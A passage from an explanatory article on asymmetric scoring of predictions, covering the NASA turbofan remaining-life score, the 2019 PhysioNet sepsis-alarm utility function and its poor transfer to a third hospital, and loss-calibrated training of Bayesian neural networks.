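The ratio of the late penalty to the early penalty grows with the size of the error. A late error's penalty is 1.3 times that of an equally large early error when both are tiny, and ten times when both are 100 cycles. The constants are easier to interpret by comparing errors with equal penalties. Being 10 cycles late is exactly as bad as being 13 cycles early, and being 20 late is as bad as being 26 early.

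The organizers posted the formula as four lines of code on 31 March 2008 and gave no reason for either constant. They seem to have chosen the constants simply to make the penalty mildly asymmetric, and nothing in the post connects them to the price of an overhaul or the risk of an engine failing in flight.

Later papers often misstate the formula or its meaning. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness* prints it correctly but reverses its meaning by describing underestimates as "late" and saying they receive the steeper penalty. *Temporal convolutional and fusional transformer model with Bi-LSTM encoder-decoder* (2025) swaps the two conditions. As printed, its formula gives a forecast that is 20 cycles late a penalty of −0.79, which is better than the 0 for a perfect forecast. The surrounding text says that late predictions are penalised more heavily, so this is probably a misprint, but anyone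 who copied the formula into a training program would reward late predictions, the more dangerous error.

### The best forecast is lower than the average

Suppose an engine is equally likely to have 40 or 80 cycles left. The mean is 60, and a forecast of 60 is the best one if the penalty is the square of the error. Under the NASA score, a forecast x between 40 and 80 has an expected penalty of

½ [exp((x − 40)/10) − 1] + ½ [exp((80 − x)/13) − 1]

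Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1/10) × exp((x − 40)/10) = (1/13) × exp((80 − x)/13)

and taking logarithms gives x = 55.9. The expected penalty there is 4.64, compared with 5.02 at 60. The shift grows with the uncertainty. If the two possible lives were 20 and 100, the mean would still be 60 but the best forecast would be about 53.

Other asymmetric losses move the forecast by different amounts. *Quantile loss* applies a fixed penalty per cycle of error, with a larger penalty for late predictions. Raising the forecast by one cycle adds the late penalty if the engine fails sooner than predicted, and removes the early penalty if it lasts longer. The expected loss is lowest when these two effects balance, which happens when the probability that the engine fails before the forecast equals 1 / (1 + cost ratio). This is the same expression as the alarm threshold for a yes-or-no decision.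 At a cost ratio of 9, the best forecast is the life that only 10% of such engines fail to reach.

The economist Hal Varian proposed *LINEX loss* in 1975 for property-tax assessments, where a low valuation loses some revenue but a high one can lead to an expensive appeal. The loss is exp(a × d) − a × d − 1, where d is the estimate minus the true value. When a is positive, the penalty grows exponentially for overestimates and roughly linearly for underestimates.

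| Loss | Best forecast for 40 or 80 cycles |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 60 |
| NASA score | 56 |
| Squared error, late errors weighted 2 to 1 | 53 |
| LINEX with a = 0.1 | 47 |
| Squared error, late errors weighted 6 to 1 | 46 |
| Quantile loss, late cycles costing 1.3 times as much | 40 |

The loss in the last row has a cost ratio of only 1.3 but gives the most cautious forecast in the table, which shows how much the shape of a loss matters. With this loss, when two lives are equally likely, any ratio above 1 makes the shorter one the best forecast.

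For engines, LINEX has a more plausible shape than the NASA score. An overhaul 100 cycles early wastes five times as much engine life as one 20 cycles early, but its NASA penalty is about 600 times as high.

### How a few engines decide the total

Exponential penalties let one bad forecast outweigh all the others. Suppose a model is 10 cycles late for each of 100 engines. Its score is 172, and its *root mean squared error* (RMSE), a measure of typical error size that ignores direction, is 10 cycles. If one of those forecasts is instead 80 cycles late, the RMSE rises to 12.8 cycles and the score to 3,150. That engine accounts for 95% of the new score. *Temporal Convolutional Memory Networks for Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Industrial Machinery* (2018) reports RMSE alongside the score for this reason.

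A safety engineer may want a steep penalty for rare, very late forecasts, and in the contest this penalty affected the ranking. Ramasso and Saxena (2014), in *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets*, list several error measures for the top ten entries. In the final round, the tenth-placed entry had a lower mean squared error than the eighth and ninth, but 65% of its forecasts were late, compared with 32% for the winner.

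Entrants also adapted to the scoring formula. The winning team capped its forecasts to reduce the risk of penalties for late predictions. The organizers had anticipated this and changed the distribution of remaining lives in the final test set, partly to expose such caps. The lowest total penalty rose from 512 on the first test set to 5,636 on the final one, which had about twice as many engines.

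Caps have since become normal practice, usually at 125 or 130 cycles. They make sense apart from the score, because a healthy engine's sensors barely change and a model has little basis for distinguishing 150 remaining cycles from 200. Under the NASA formula, however, a cap guarantees a penalty for every engine with more cycles left than the cap. Adeel (2026), in *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS*, tested models capped at 125 cycles on FD002, where 57 of the 259 test engines had more than 125 cycles left. With that cap, an engine with 195 cycles left receives a penalty of at least 217, about as much as 34 engines whose predictions are each 20 cycles late.

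In one comparison, Adeel adjusted the sensor readings for flight conditions. This lowered the RMSE from 29.2 to 28.2 cycles but raised the NASA score from 12,616 to 13,289. The rise could be due to the sample of engines, though it appeared in eight of ten runs with different random seeds. Early predictions contributed about 12,600 of the 13,289 points and late ones about 690, so the score almost entirely reflected early predictions even though it penalises late ones more heavily.

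Many of those early errors may not matter in practice. According to the textbook *Machine Learning for Engineering Systems Health Management*, engineers typically start predicting remaining life only once a component's health has fallen below some threshold. A maintenance department might therefore never request a forecast for an engine with 195 good flights left.

The total also grows with the number of engines, so *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) divides it by that number. *Causal Inference based Transfer Learning with LLMs* (2025) notes that studies of N-CMAPSS, NASA's newer engine data, use different test sets, so their scores usually can't be compared, but it still reports a score because this is customary in the field. A later PHM contest, described in *Remaining Useful Life Prediction of Aircraft Engines*, averaged the penalty per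 engine and gave equal weight to that average and the RMSE. If every forecast is late by the same number of cycles, the RMSE contributes more to the result up to about 36 cycles, and the exponential penalty contributes more beyond that.

According to *SARNet* (2025), each forecast in the 2012 PHM contest, which concerned bearings, earned up to one point, and the reward halved when the forecast was 5% late or 20% early. That is a ratio of four to one, compared with 1.3 to one in NASA's constants. Because errors were measured as percentages, an error of 10 cycles also counted for more when failure was near. A forecast 10 cycles late earned half a point if 200 cycles remained, but about a thousandth of a point if 20 remained. No single forecast could lose more than one point, which removed the problem of outliers but meant that forecasts 50% and 200% late scored almost the same.

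### Training on the asymmetric loss

A model trained on squared error learns to predict the mean, which is the wrong target if users will judge it by an asymmetric score. *CruiseBench* (2026), a benchmark based on N-CMAPSS, has this mismatch because it trains models on squared error and uses the NASA formula only for evaluation. A team could probably improve its score there just by lowering its forecasts.

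The obvious remedy is to train on the score itself. Abdullah's *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model* (2026) did this with a neural network on FD001 and concluded that the network's errors had shifted towards safe underestimates. The reported results don't support that conclusion, because the mean error on the 100 test engines was +1.12 cycles, which means the forecasts were slightly late on average. Most forecasts could still have been early if a few were very late, but the loss is meant to prevent very late forecasts. The paper also gives two different scores for the same test, 922 and 1,167, and presents 1,167 as better than the 980 of a network trained on squared error, although lower scores are better. It doesn't test the same network trained on squared error, so the effect of the loss remains unknown.

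*A Visualization for Comparative Analysis of Regression Models* (2026) compares two identical networks trained on the same industrial maintenance data with different asymmetric squared-error losses. One loss penalizes overestimates about six times as heavily as underestimates, and the other about twice as heavily. For the engine with 40 or 80 cycles left, those weights would give forecasts of about 46 and 53 cycles. Because only the loss differs, any difference between the networks' forecasts reflects the designers' preferences rather than how well each network uses the sensor data.

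In *Bifurcated Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, Belaunzaran, Nappa and colleagues (2026) trained a network that outputs a forecast and its uncertainty. While an engine looks healthy, their system relies mainly on survival statistics for the whole fleet, which avoids the usual cap. As the sensors begin to show wear, the system gives more weight to the network, whose training loss adds an extra penalty for late predictions. The forecast therefore already reflects a preference for early errors over late ones, so an airline that subtracts its own safety margin would account for the harm of lateness twice.

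### Scoring the maintenance decision instead

A metric can instead score what the airline does with the forecast. Yang and Letourneau proposed one in 2007, based on how much an organization would save by deploying a model. It can lead to quite different forecasts than the NASA formula does.

Suppose the airline must set the overhaul date now for the earlier engine, which has either 40 or 80 cycles left. Each usable flight lost to an early overhaul costs 1. If the engine reaches its limit before the overhaul, the airline grounds it at once and pays a fixed cost K for the disruption.

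| Overhaul after | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 40 cycles | 20 |
| 56 cycles | K/2 + 12 |
| 80 cycles | K/2 |

The airline should choose 40 cycles if K is above 40, and 80 if K is below 40. It should never choose 56, the forecast that minimizes the NASA score, because 56 is too late for the shorter-lived engine and wastes 24 flights of the longer-lived one. A single number between two distinct possibilities is a poor summary of them, whether late or early errors are penalized more.

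The fixed cost makes sense only if someone notices when the engine reaches its limit. If nobody does, the airline keeps flying a worn engine and each further flight adds danger, so a penalty that grows with lateness makes more sense. Most airlines would also update the forecast after every flight, so the score should depend on when a warning arrives, as with sepsis alarms. Either way, the designer needs to know the cost of a disruption, the value of a wasted flight and the risk of flying past the limit. The simulated data include none of these figures, which would have to come from an airline's records.

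## Sepsis alarms: a utility function that changes by the hour

Sepsis develops when the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. It kills about 270,000 people a year in the United States, and early antibiotics improve a patient's chances. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) cites research on septic shock, a severe form, in which mortality rose by 3.6–9.9% with each hour of delay. The value of an alarm therefore depends on when it sounds. A warning a day ahead may come too early for anyone to act on, and one a few hours after onset may only repeat what the doctors already know.

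The paper describes a contest that PhysioNet, an online archive of medical data, held in 2019 with the Computing in Cardiology conference. The organizers ranked the entries by a utility function they wrote, in which an alarm's value depends on how many hours before or after the onset of sepsis it comes.

### Hourly decisions in three hospital systems

The data came from intensive care units in three US hospital systems: Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (hospital A), Emory University Hospital (hospital B) and a third that the organizers did not name (hospital C). Each patient's record had one row per hour and up to 40 variables, such as heart rate, blood test results and age. For every hour, an entry had to classify the patient as developing sepsis or not, using only the data up to that point.

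The organizers published 40,336 records from hospitals A and B and kept 24,819 records from all three hospitals for testing. (A later paper by two of them, Reyna and Clifford (2020), *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes*, gives 22,761.) 104 teams submitted 853 entries, and 88 teams had a final entry that ran on the whole test set. Teams could check up to ten entries against the hidden records from hospital A. The organizers ran only one entry per team on hospital C's records, at the end, so nobody could tune a system to that hospital.

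A time-dependent utility needs an exact time of onset. The organizers searched each record for suspicion of infection and for organ failure. They dated suspicion from the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, provided that the antibiotics continued for at least 72 hours. They defined organ failure as a rise of two points within 24 hours on a standard scale called SOFA. If organ failure came no more than 24 hours before or 12 hours after suspicion, the patient had sepsis, and the earlier event marked its onset, so for some patients onset is the time when a doctor ordered a test or a drug.

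### What an alarm is worth at each hour

*Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2019) gives the contest's scoring rules. An alarm earns a reward between 12 hours before sepsis onset and 3 hours after it, with a maximum of 1 at 6 hours before. The absence of an alarm has no penalty until 6 hours before onset, and the penalty then grows to 2 at 3 hours after. An alarm more than 12 hours before onset has a penalty of 0.05, as does each hour of alarm for a patient who never develops sepsis. The values change linearly between these points.

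| Time | Utility of alarm | Utility of silence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours before onset | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 9 hours before | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 hours before | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 hours before | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| Onset | 0.33 | −1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 hours after | 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 |
| Any hour, no sepsis | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The reward for an alarm peaks 6 hours before onset, but the decision depends on the difference between the scores for an alarm and for silence. That difference keeps rising until 3 hours after onset, because the penalty for silence grows faster than the reward shrinks, and by then it is twice as large as it was 6 hours before onset. This is a strange way to score an early-warning system, especially when onset is the time of a doctor's order, because the doctor already suspects an infection by then and an alarm in the next 3 hours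 adds little.

Dividing each difference by 0.05 gives a cost ratio of 20 at 6 hours before onset and 40 at 3 hours after, which correspond to decision thresholds of 4.8% and 2.4%. The time of onset isn't known when the prediction is made, so the threshold has to be based on an average. The average difference over the 15 hourly decisions at which an alarm helps is 1.17, which gives a cost ratio of 23. The alarm should sound when the probability that the patient is in one of those 15 hours exceeds about 4%.

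### One patient on the normalized scale

Raw totals depend on how many patients a hospital has, so the organizers rescaled them:

Normalized score = (U_total − U_silent) / (U_perfect − U_silent)

A system that never raises an alarm scores 0, and one that makes the best decision in every hour scores 1. The contest applied the formula to the total over all patients, but a single patient illustrates it. Suppose sepsis begins in hour 48 of a patient's stay and the record runs from hour 1 to hour 51. Never raising an alarm gives a total utility of −10. Raising one in every hour from 37 to 51 is best and gives 7.5, so the range is 17.5.

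| Alarm pattern | Total utility | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −10.00 | 0 |
| Once, in hour 42 | −9.00 | 0.06 |
| Every hour from 48 (onset) | −2.67 | 0.42 |
| Every hour from 44 | 2.89 | 0.74 |
| Every hour from 42 | 5.00 | 0.86 |
| Every hour from 1 | 5.75 | 0.90 |
| Every hour from 37 | 7.50 | 1 |

The second row shows a limitation of scoring each hour separately. A single alarm six hours before onset could save the patient if a doctor responds, but it scores almost nothing because the system loses points for not repeating the alarm over the next nine hours. To score well, the system has to repeat the alarm every hour, even if someone has already come to the bedside.

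The "every hour from 1" row is more worrying because a system that sounds from admission, nearly two days before the sepsis, scores higher than one that starts exactly 6 hours ahead, when the reward is highest. The 35 alarms that come too early lower its score by only 1.75 in total, less than the 2.5 it gains by alarming 7 to 11 hours before onset.

Constant alarms score poorly because most patients do not have sepsis. In the public data, 2,932 of the 40,336 patients had sepsis, or about one for every 13 without it. The average record lasted roughly 39 hours. If a system raised an alarm every hour, then for each patient with sepsis, false alarms on the other 13 would subtract about 25 from the utility, while alarms for the septic patient would add at most 17.5, for a score of about −0.4. A good system can still raise many false alarms, since a perfect response to one septic patient offsets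 350 hours of them.

### Turning the utility into training weights

Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry, in *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, proved that a designer can convert any utility function of this kind into weights on the training data. For each patient-hour i, let γ_i be the utility of an alarm minus the utility of silence, the last column of the first table. If γ_i is positive, an alarm is the right decision, and if it is negative, silence is. The wrong decision always loses the amount |γ_i|. So for any system,

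Total utility = Σ (best utility available in hour i) − Σ |γ_i| × [wrong in hour i]

where the square bracket equals 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The first sum is the same for every system. Maximizing total utility therefore means minimizing the second sum, which is a *weighted 0–1 loss*, a count of mistakes in which each mistake has its own price.

Each hour therefore becomes a training example with a label and a weight. The hour 3 hours before onset is labeled "alarm" and has a weight of 1.33. The hour 20 hours before onset is labeled "silence" and has a weight of 0.05, even though the patient will develop sepsis. The proof works for any yes-or-no decision whose utility doesn't depend on the other decisions. It would not cover a utility function in which the first alarm is useful and repeated alarms are a nuisance.

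Learning algorithms have trouble minimizing a count of mistakes directly, because the count jumps when a decision flips and stays flat otherwise. Hammoud and colleagues replaced this count with a smooth function, the weighted logarithmic loss. They trained a sequence of 100 decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, on the last 20 hours of each patient's data. If a model minimized this loss perfectly, its best threshold would be 0.5, with no further adjustment for costs. Real models don't fit perfectly, so the team tried every possible threshold on the training data and kept the one with the highest utility, which also avoids counting the costs twice. The entry finished sixth of 78 ranked teams, with a score of 0.332.

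The winners, Morrill, Kormilitzin and colleagues, used the same difference to train their model. *The Signature-Based Model for Early Detection of Sepsis* (2019) describes a regression model built on *signatures*, numbers that summarize how several measurements change together over time. According to *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* (2022), the team replaced the yes-or-no labels with the utility of predicting sepsis minus the utility of not predicting it, so that the hours when the prediction affected utility most had the most influence on the model.

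In *Early Sepsis Prediction with Deep Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Shang and colleagues used the score itself as the reward for a system that learns by trial and error. Their system came only 55th, but it had the best result of any entry at hospital C.

### Below zero at the third hospital

The leading entries did well on new patients from the two hospitals they had trained on, and worse than silence at the third.

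| Entry | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (Morrill and colleagues) | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 | 0.360 |
| 2nd | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 | 0.345 |
| 3rd | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 | 0.339 |
| 4th | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 | 0.337 |
| 5th | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 | 0.337 |
| Organizers' example model | 0.220 | 0.099 | 0.044 | 0.159 |

In the full table that Reyna and Clifford published, 74 of the 88 entries scored below zero at hospital C, 12 scored above zero, and two scored exactly zero at all three hospitals. The highest score at hospital C was 0.193, by Hong and colleagues. The simple regression model that the organizers had supplied as an example outscored all five leading teams there.

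These failures barely affected the ranking. The winner's four scores imply that hospital C contributed only about 13% of the utility available in the test set. If the winning system had raised no alarms at hospital C, its overall score would have risen from 0.360 to about 0.376.

The same entries transferred well when judged by AUROC. Reyna and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which equal 1 if the entries rank in the same order at two hospitals and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

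| Pair of hospitals | Order by AUROC | Order by utility |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.973 | 0.949 |
| A and C | 0.938 | −0.033 |
| B and C | 0.947 | 0.013 |

Knowing which entry had the highest utility at hospital A helped in choosing one for hospital B but not for hospital C. Within hospital C, entries' AUROC and utility were almost uncorrelated (0.054), whereas the correlation was 0.791 at A and 0.839 at B.

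The AUROC column shows only that the entries kept their order, which could happen even if every one of them became worse at telling patients apart. Pimentel, Mahdi and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Model for Reliable Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU*, report both measures for one system that they trained on hospital A and tested on hospital B. Its AUROC fell from 0.827 to 0.769, and its utility fell by almost half, from 0.427 to 0.225. Discrimination therefore worsened at the new hospital, but much less than utility did.

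### Why the threshold failed and the ranking survived

Compared with silence, an alarm in the 12 hours before onset or the 3 hours after it never lowers the total score. Only alarms for patients without sepsis and alarms that come too early lower it. The negative normalized scores at hospital C therefore mean that the leading systems raised so many needless alarms that the penalties outweighed everything they gained from detecting sepsis.

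*Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath et al., 2024) describes negative utility as a failure to detect sepsis in time, which is wrong because a system that misses every case scores 0.

A shift in a model's probabilities can cause too many alarms. Suppose a model at hospital A gives typical patients without sepsis a probability of 2% and typical patients with it 8%, and the alarm threshold is 4%. The model has also learned to give higher probabilities to patients who have frequent blood tests, because doctors at hospital A order them when they are worried. If hospital C tests everyone frequently, the model might triple all its probabilities, to 6% and 24%. The patients are still in the same order, so AUROC is unchanged, but now even typical patients without sepsis set off the alarm. A threshold of 12% would restore the old decisions, but finding it requires data on which patients at hospital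 C developed sepsis, which the teams did not have.

This mechanism could plausibly explain the failure in the contest, though nobody has shown that it did. Reyna and colleagues warn that systems that had learned one hospital's data-collection habits did badly. Many entries used those habits on purpose. Hammoud and colleagues gave their model the number of hours since each measurement, and PhysioNet's results list the fifth-placed team's paper as *Utilizing Informative Missingness for Early Prediction of Sepsis*.

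A difference in how common sepsis is would have a similar effect even if the model's error rates stayed the same. Compare an eager system, which earns 60% of the available utility and alarms in 15% of the hours of patients without sepsis, with a cautious one, which earns 25% and alarms in 3% of those hours. With stays of 39 hours, their normalized scores are:

| Share of patients with sepsis | Eager system | Cautious system |
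|---|---|---|
| 7.3% (the public data) | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 2% | −0.22 | 0.09 |

The order reverses because a hospital with less sepsis has more false alarms for each case caught. The scores at hospital C fit this pattern fairly well. Of the 12 entries that scored above zero there, eight had scored 0.22 or less at hospital A. The entry that finished 11th was an exception. It scored 0.382 at A, 0.335 at B and 0.048 at C, so a system could do well at the first two hospitals without doing harm at the third.

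Reyna and Clifford later combined 70 of the entries by voting. For hospitals A and B, they raised an alarm if at least half of the selected systems did. For hospital C, they required all but one to agree because they expected the systems to be less reliable there. The combined system did modestly better than the individual ones at each hospital. The stricter rule helped at hospital C, which is further evidence that the original thresholds were too low there. Voting could not improve the predictions further because the systems mostly made the same mistakes on the same patients.

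Wolfrath and colleagues blame overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data, and argue that simpler models would have been more consistent. Some entries did overfit, including one that scored 0.821 on its training records from hospital A but only 0.288 on new patients from the same hospital. The winner, however, scored 0.442 in cross-validation on hospital A's public records and 0.433 on its hidden ones. It had learned something real about patients at hospitals A and B that did not hold at C. The organizers' simple example model stayed above zero at hospital C, but it had only about half the winner's score at A and less than a quarter at B.

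Reyna and Clifford compared the hospitals one variable at a time and found them broadly alike, but they concede that hospital C may have differed so much in its combinations of variables, its patients or its clinical practices that no system could have performed well there without local data.

*Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* reports such differences from an attempt to move TREWScore, a model that predicts septic shock, to a new intensive care unit. Staff there could easily match only 38 of the model's 54 inputs to their own records. About 31% of their sepsis patients went into shock, compared with 23% in an American research database, and the median time until shock was 44 hours instead of 20. A utility function based on hours would need new time points and a new threshold in such a unit.

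### Where the values came from and what they leave out

Hong and colleagues state that physicians designed the score. The organizers explain only that the values reflect "the broad clinical realities of sepsis detection and treatment" and that a hospital can change them to suit its own preferences. They report no survey of doctors or patients and no calculation from outcomes. The 0.05 penalty for a false alarm matters most because it determines how many false alarms are acceptable, but the paper doesn't explain why the organizers chose it over 0.02 or 0.2. At 0.2, the average cost ratio would fall from 23 to 6 and the threshold would rise from 4% to about 15%.

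Hammoud and colleagues optimized their system for the contest, then evaluated it by patient instead of by hour, counting a patient as flagged from the first alarm. At the threshold with the highest utility, the system flagged 45% of the patients without sepsis. Sepsis was so rare that at most about one in seven flagged patients could have had it. For the patients with sepsis whom the system caught, the median first alarm came 27 hours before onset, far outside the window in which the contest rewarded alarms.

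They attribute this to the utility function, in which an error at onset weighs 33 times as much as an error more than 12 hours before it. Raising a patient's risk score at onset is therefore worthwhile even if the scores for many earlier hours rise too. The single-patient example above supports this explanation, since alarming from admission scored 0.90. But the function may not be the only cause. Of 407 patients with sepsis, 283 had a higher risk score 15 hours before onset than at onset, which suggests that the data didn't distinguish well between patients about to develop sepsis and patients who were simply very ill. The team did not train a second model with a heavier penalty for early alarms, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

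The function also treats the harm from false alarms as fixed. Reyna and colleagues justify the penalty partly by *alarm fatigue*, the tendency of staff to ignore alarms after too many false ones. Alarm fatigue harms patients with sepsis because staff act on fewer true alarms. In the single-patient example, an alarm from hour 42 onward is worth 15 more than silence. If false alarms reduce the share of true ones that staff act on from 90% to 60%, the loss is 4.5 per patient with sepsis, equal to 90 hours of false alarms at the official penalty of 0.05 per hour. That penalty could be right on a quiet ward but much too low on one where staff have stopped responding to alarms.

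The organizers recommend their score for wider use in hospitals because, unlike AUROC, it depends on actual decisions and their timing. The general approach seems right, but recommending these particular utility values seems premature. A hospital that adopted them unchanged would favor a system that sounds alarms early and frequently.

### Sepsis alarms in hospitals

The best-known test of a widely used sepsis alarm dates from 2021, when University of Michigan researchers examined a model that Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, had built into its software. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the threshold they tested, it flagged 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%).

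About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis, but an alarm could have improved care for only one in 38. These were the 183 flagged patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly. The one-in-eight rate might seem acceptable at a cost ratio of 20 or more, but it includes patients whom doctors had already treated. The contest's utility function does not account for this difference because it gives the same reward for an alarm whether or not a doctor has already acted.

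Better results came in 2022 from a study of TREWS, a successor to TREWScore, in five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they had received antibiotics, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The study was not randomized, so patients whose alarms got a quick response may have differed in other ways. The comparison suggests that much of an alarm's value depends on what the staff do next, which the contest could not measure because it used old records.

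Some designers try to reduce alarms by changing the rule that triggers them. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* describes a system that records a warning whenever the predicted probability crosses 0.5 and sounds an alarm only after a set number of warnings within a set number of hours. Clinicians can choose both numbers. The rule filters out brief spikes, but it also delays true alarms. In the single-patient example, waiting for three warnings in a row would delay the first alarm from hour 42 to hour 44 and lower the score from 0.86 to 0.74. Under the contest's scoring, the delay is worthwhile if it prevents more than 42 hours of false alarms for each patient with sepsis.

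Test results for such rules also depend on what share of the test patients have sepsis. The SepsisAI study used one test set with 432 septic and 432 non-septic patients, and another with 34 septic and 432 non-septic patients, which is close to the proportion in its full data. If a system caught 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 10% of other patients, 11% of its alarms would be false in the first set and 61% in the second, which is roughly the rate nurses would see on the ward.

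## Training a neural network towards the costliest errors: diagnosis and road scenes

Hammoud and colleagues used the sepsis utility function in training by giving each patient-hour its own weight. Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue that weighting works badly when some training labels are wrong. Their method adds a term that depends on the utility function to the ordinary training loss. They tested it on simulated diabetes patients, handwritten digits and photographs of streets.

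The method is a form of *loss-calibrated inference*, which adjusts an approximate model to suit the decision that depends on it. "Calibrated" here means tuned to a table of error costs, and the method can worsen calibration in the usual sense.

### A good approximation can lead to a bad decision

The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes an unknown quantity by a probability distribution and updates it to a *posterior* distribution as data arrive. With the exact posterior, researchers can calculate it first and bring in the error costs afterwards without making worse decisions. They can't calculate it exactly for most modern models, so they replace it with a simpler distribution, such as a bell curve. They often choose the one that has the smallest *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the posterior. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ overall.

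*Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) uses a nuclear power plant to show how an approximation that closely matches a probability distribution overall can still lead to the wrong action. An operator who is unsure of the plant's temperature can shut it down at a moderate cost, or keep it running and risk a meltdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the temperature is near 300 degrees with probability 95% and near 400 with probability 5%, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees in each case. The plant melts down above 380 degrees, and a meltdown costs 100 times as much as a shutdown. The operator should shut the plant down if the probability of exceeding 380 degrees is above 1%, and here it is about 4.9%, so shutting down is the right action.

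A bell curve centred on 300 describes the likelier case well but gives almost no chance of a meltdown. A bell curve with the same mean and spread as the whole posterior is centred on 305 and puts the chance of a meltdown at 0.09%. Relying on either curve would mean keeping the plant running. A third curve, centred on 300 with a standard deviation of 40, describes the likely temperatures badly, but it puts the chance of a meltdown at 2.3%, which is high enough to lead to the right action.

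Unequal costs also change how accurate an approximation has to be. Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, measures how far a model is from changing its decision by the smallest KL divergence needed to move its prediction across the decision threshold. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5, and a predicted probability of 0.10 is at a distance of 0.51. At a cost ratio of 10, the threshold is 1/11 and the distance falls to 0.0005, so a tiny error in the approximation can flip the decision. A flipped decision does little harm if the true probability is also close to the threshold, so Plummer lets the user set a tolerance for the expected loss.

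### A network with uncertain weights

A neural network turns inputs, such as blood test results, into probabilities using adjustable numbers called *weights*. Ordinary training searches for one set of weights that fits the training data, but many different sets may fit about equally well and still give different predictions for a new patient. A *Bayesian neural network* therefore keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions of all plausible networks. With thousands or millions of weights, it is infeasible to compute the exact *posterior*, which is the distribution over the weights given the training data.

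Cobb and colleagues approximate it with *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of the network's units each time an input passes through. Several passes for the same patient give different answers. Their average serves as the predicted probability, and their spread shows how uncertain the prediction is. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes another common choice, which gives each weight a bell curve of possible values and draws new weights from these curves for each pass.

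Dropout takes little extra work, since many networks already use it in training, but it is a crude approximation. For such models, Lacoste-Julien and colleagues recommend taking the error costs into account early.

### Choosing a diagnosis from a table of costs

In the diabetes example, a patient is healthy, mildly ill or severely ill, and each wrong diagnosis has a cost in pounds. Telling a severely ill patient that she is healthy costs £100, more than any other error, and a correct diagnosis costs nothing. Cobb and colleagues convert each cost into a utility by dividing it by 50 and subtracting the result from 2, so costs from £0 to £100 become utilities from 2.0 to 0.0.

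Suppose a patient's probabilities, averaged over the dropout passes, are 0.5 for healthy, 0.3 for mild and 0.2 for severe. The last column weights the utilities by these probabilities.

| Diagnosis | Truly healthy | Truly mild | Truly severe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.30 |
| Mild | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.46 |
| Severe | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.37 |

The system should diagnose mild diabetes, even though the patient is more likely to be healthy. This extends the threshold rule to three options.

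The paper calls these utilities "rather arbitrary" and suggests that health organizations would set the real ones. They also penalize missed illness and false alarms fairly similarly. Calling a severely ill patient healthy costs £100 and calling a healthy patient severely ill costs £45, a ratio of only 2.2. For mild diabetes, the ratio is 1.25. A doctor who would accept nine needless biopsies to find one cancer has a much stronger preference for avoiding missed cases than these utilities express.

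### Adding utility to the training loss

So far the utility table enters only when the network makes a diagnosis. To bring it into training, let w stand for the weights, h for the diagnoses that the network assigns to the training patients, and G(h | w) for the expected utility of those diagnoses if w were the right weights. The aim is to make G(h), the average of G(h | w) over the posterior, as large as possible. Since the posterior is unavailable, Cobb and colleagues follow the 2011 derivation and bring in an approximate distribution q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, which gives

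log G(h) ≥ −KL(q, posterior) + average over q of log G(h | w)

Standard methods already maximize the first term on the right, because it measures how closely q matches the posterior. The second term is new. For a dropout network, maximizing the right-hand side amounts to minimizing

−Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) + ‖w‖² − Σ log [Σ_c u(hᵢ, c) × p(c | xᵢ, w)]

Here xᵢ is patient i's test results, yᵢ is the recorded label, c runs over the possible conditions and u is the utility table. The first sum penalizes the network for giving the recorded label a low probability, and ‖w‖² discourages extreme weights; together they form the ordinary dropout loss. The last sum is the added penalty, the negative logarithm of the expected utility of the diagnosis hᵢ.

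The penalty depends on hᵢ and the best hᵢ depends on the network, so training alternates between the two:

1. Run each patient in a small batch through the network several times with random dropout.
2. Give each patient the diagnosis with the highest average utility.
3. Hold those diagnoses fixed and adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss.
4. Repeat with a new batch until the weights settle.

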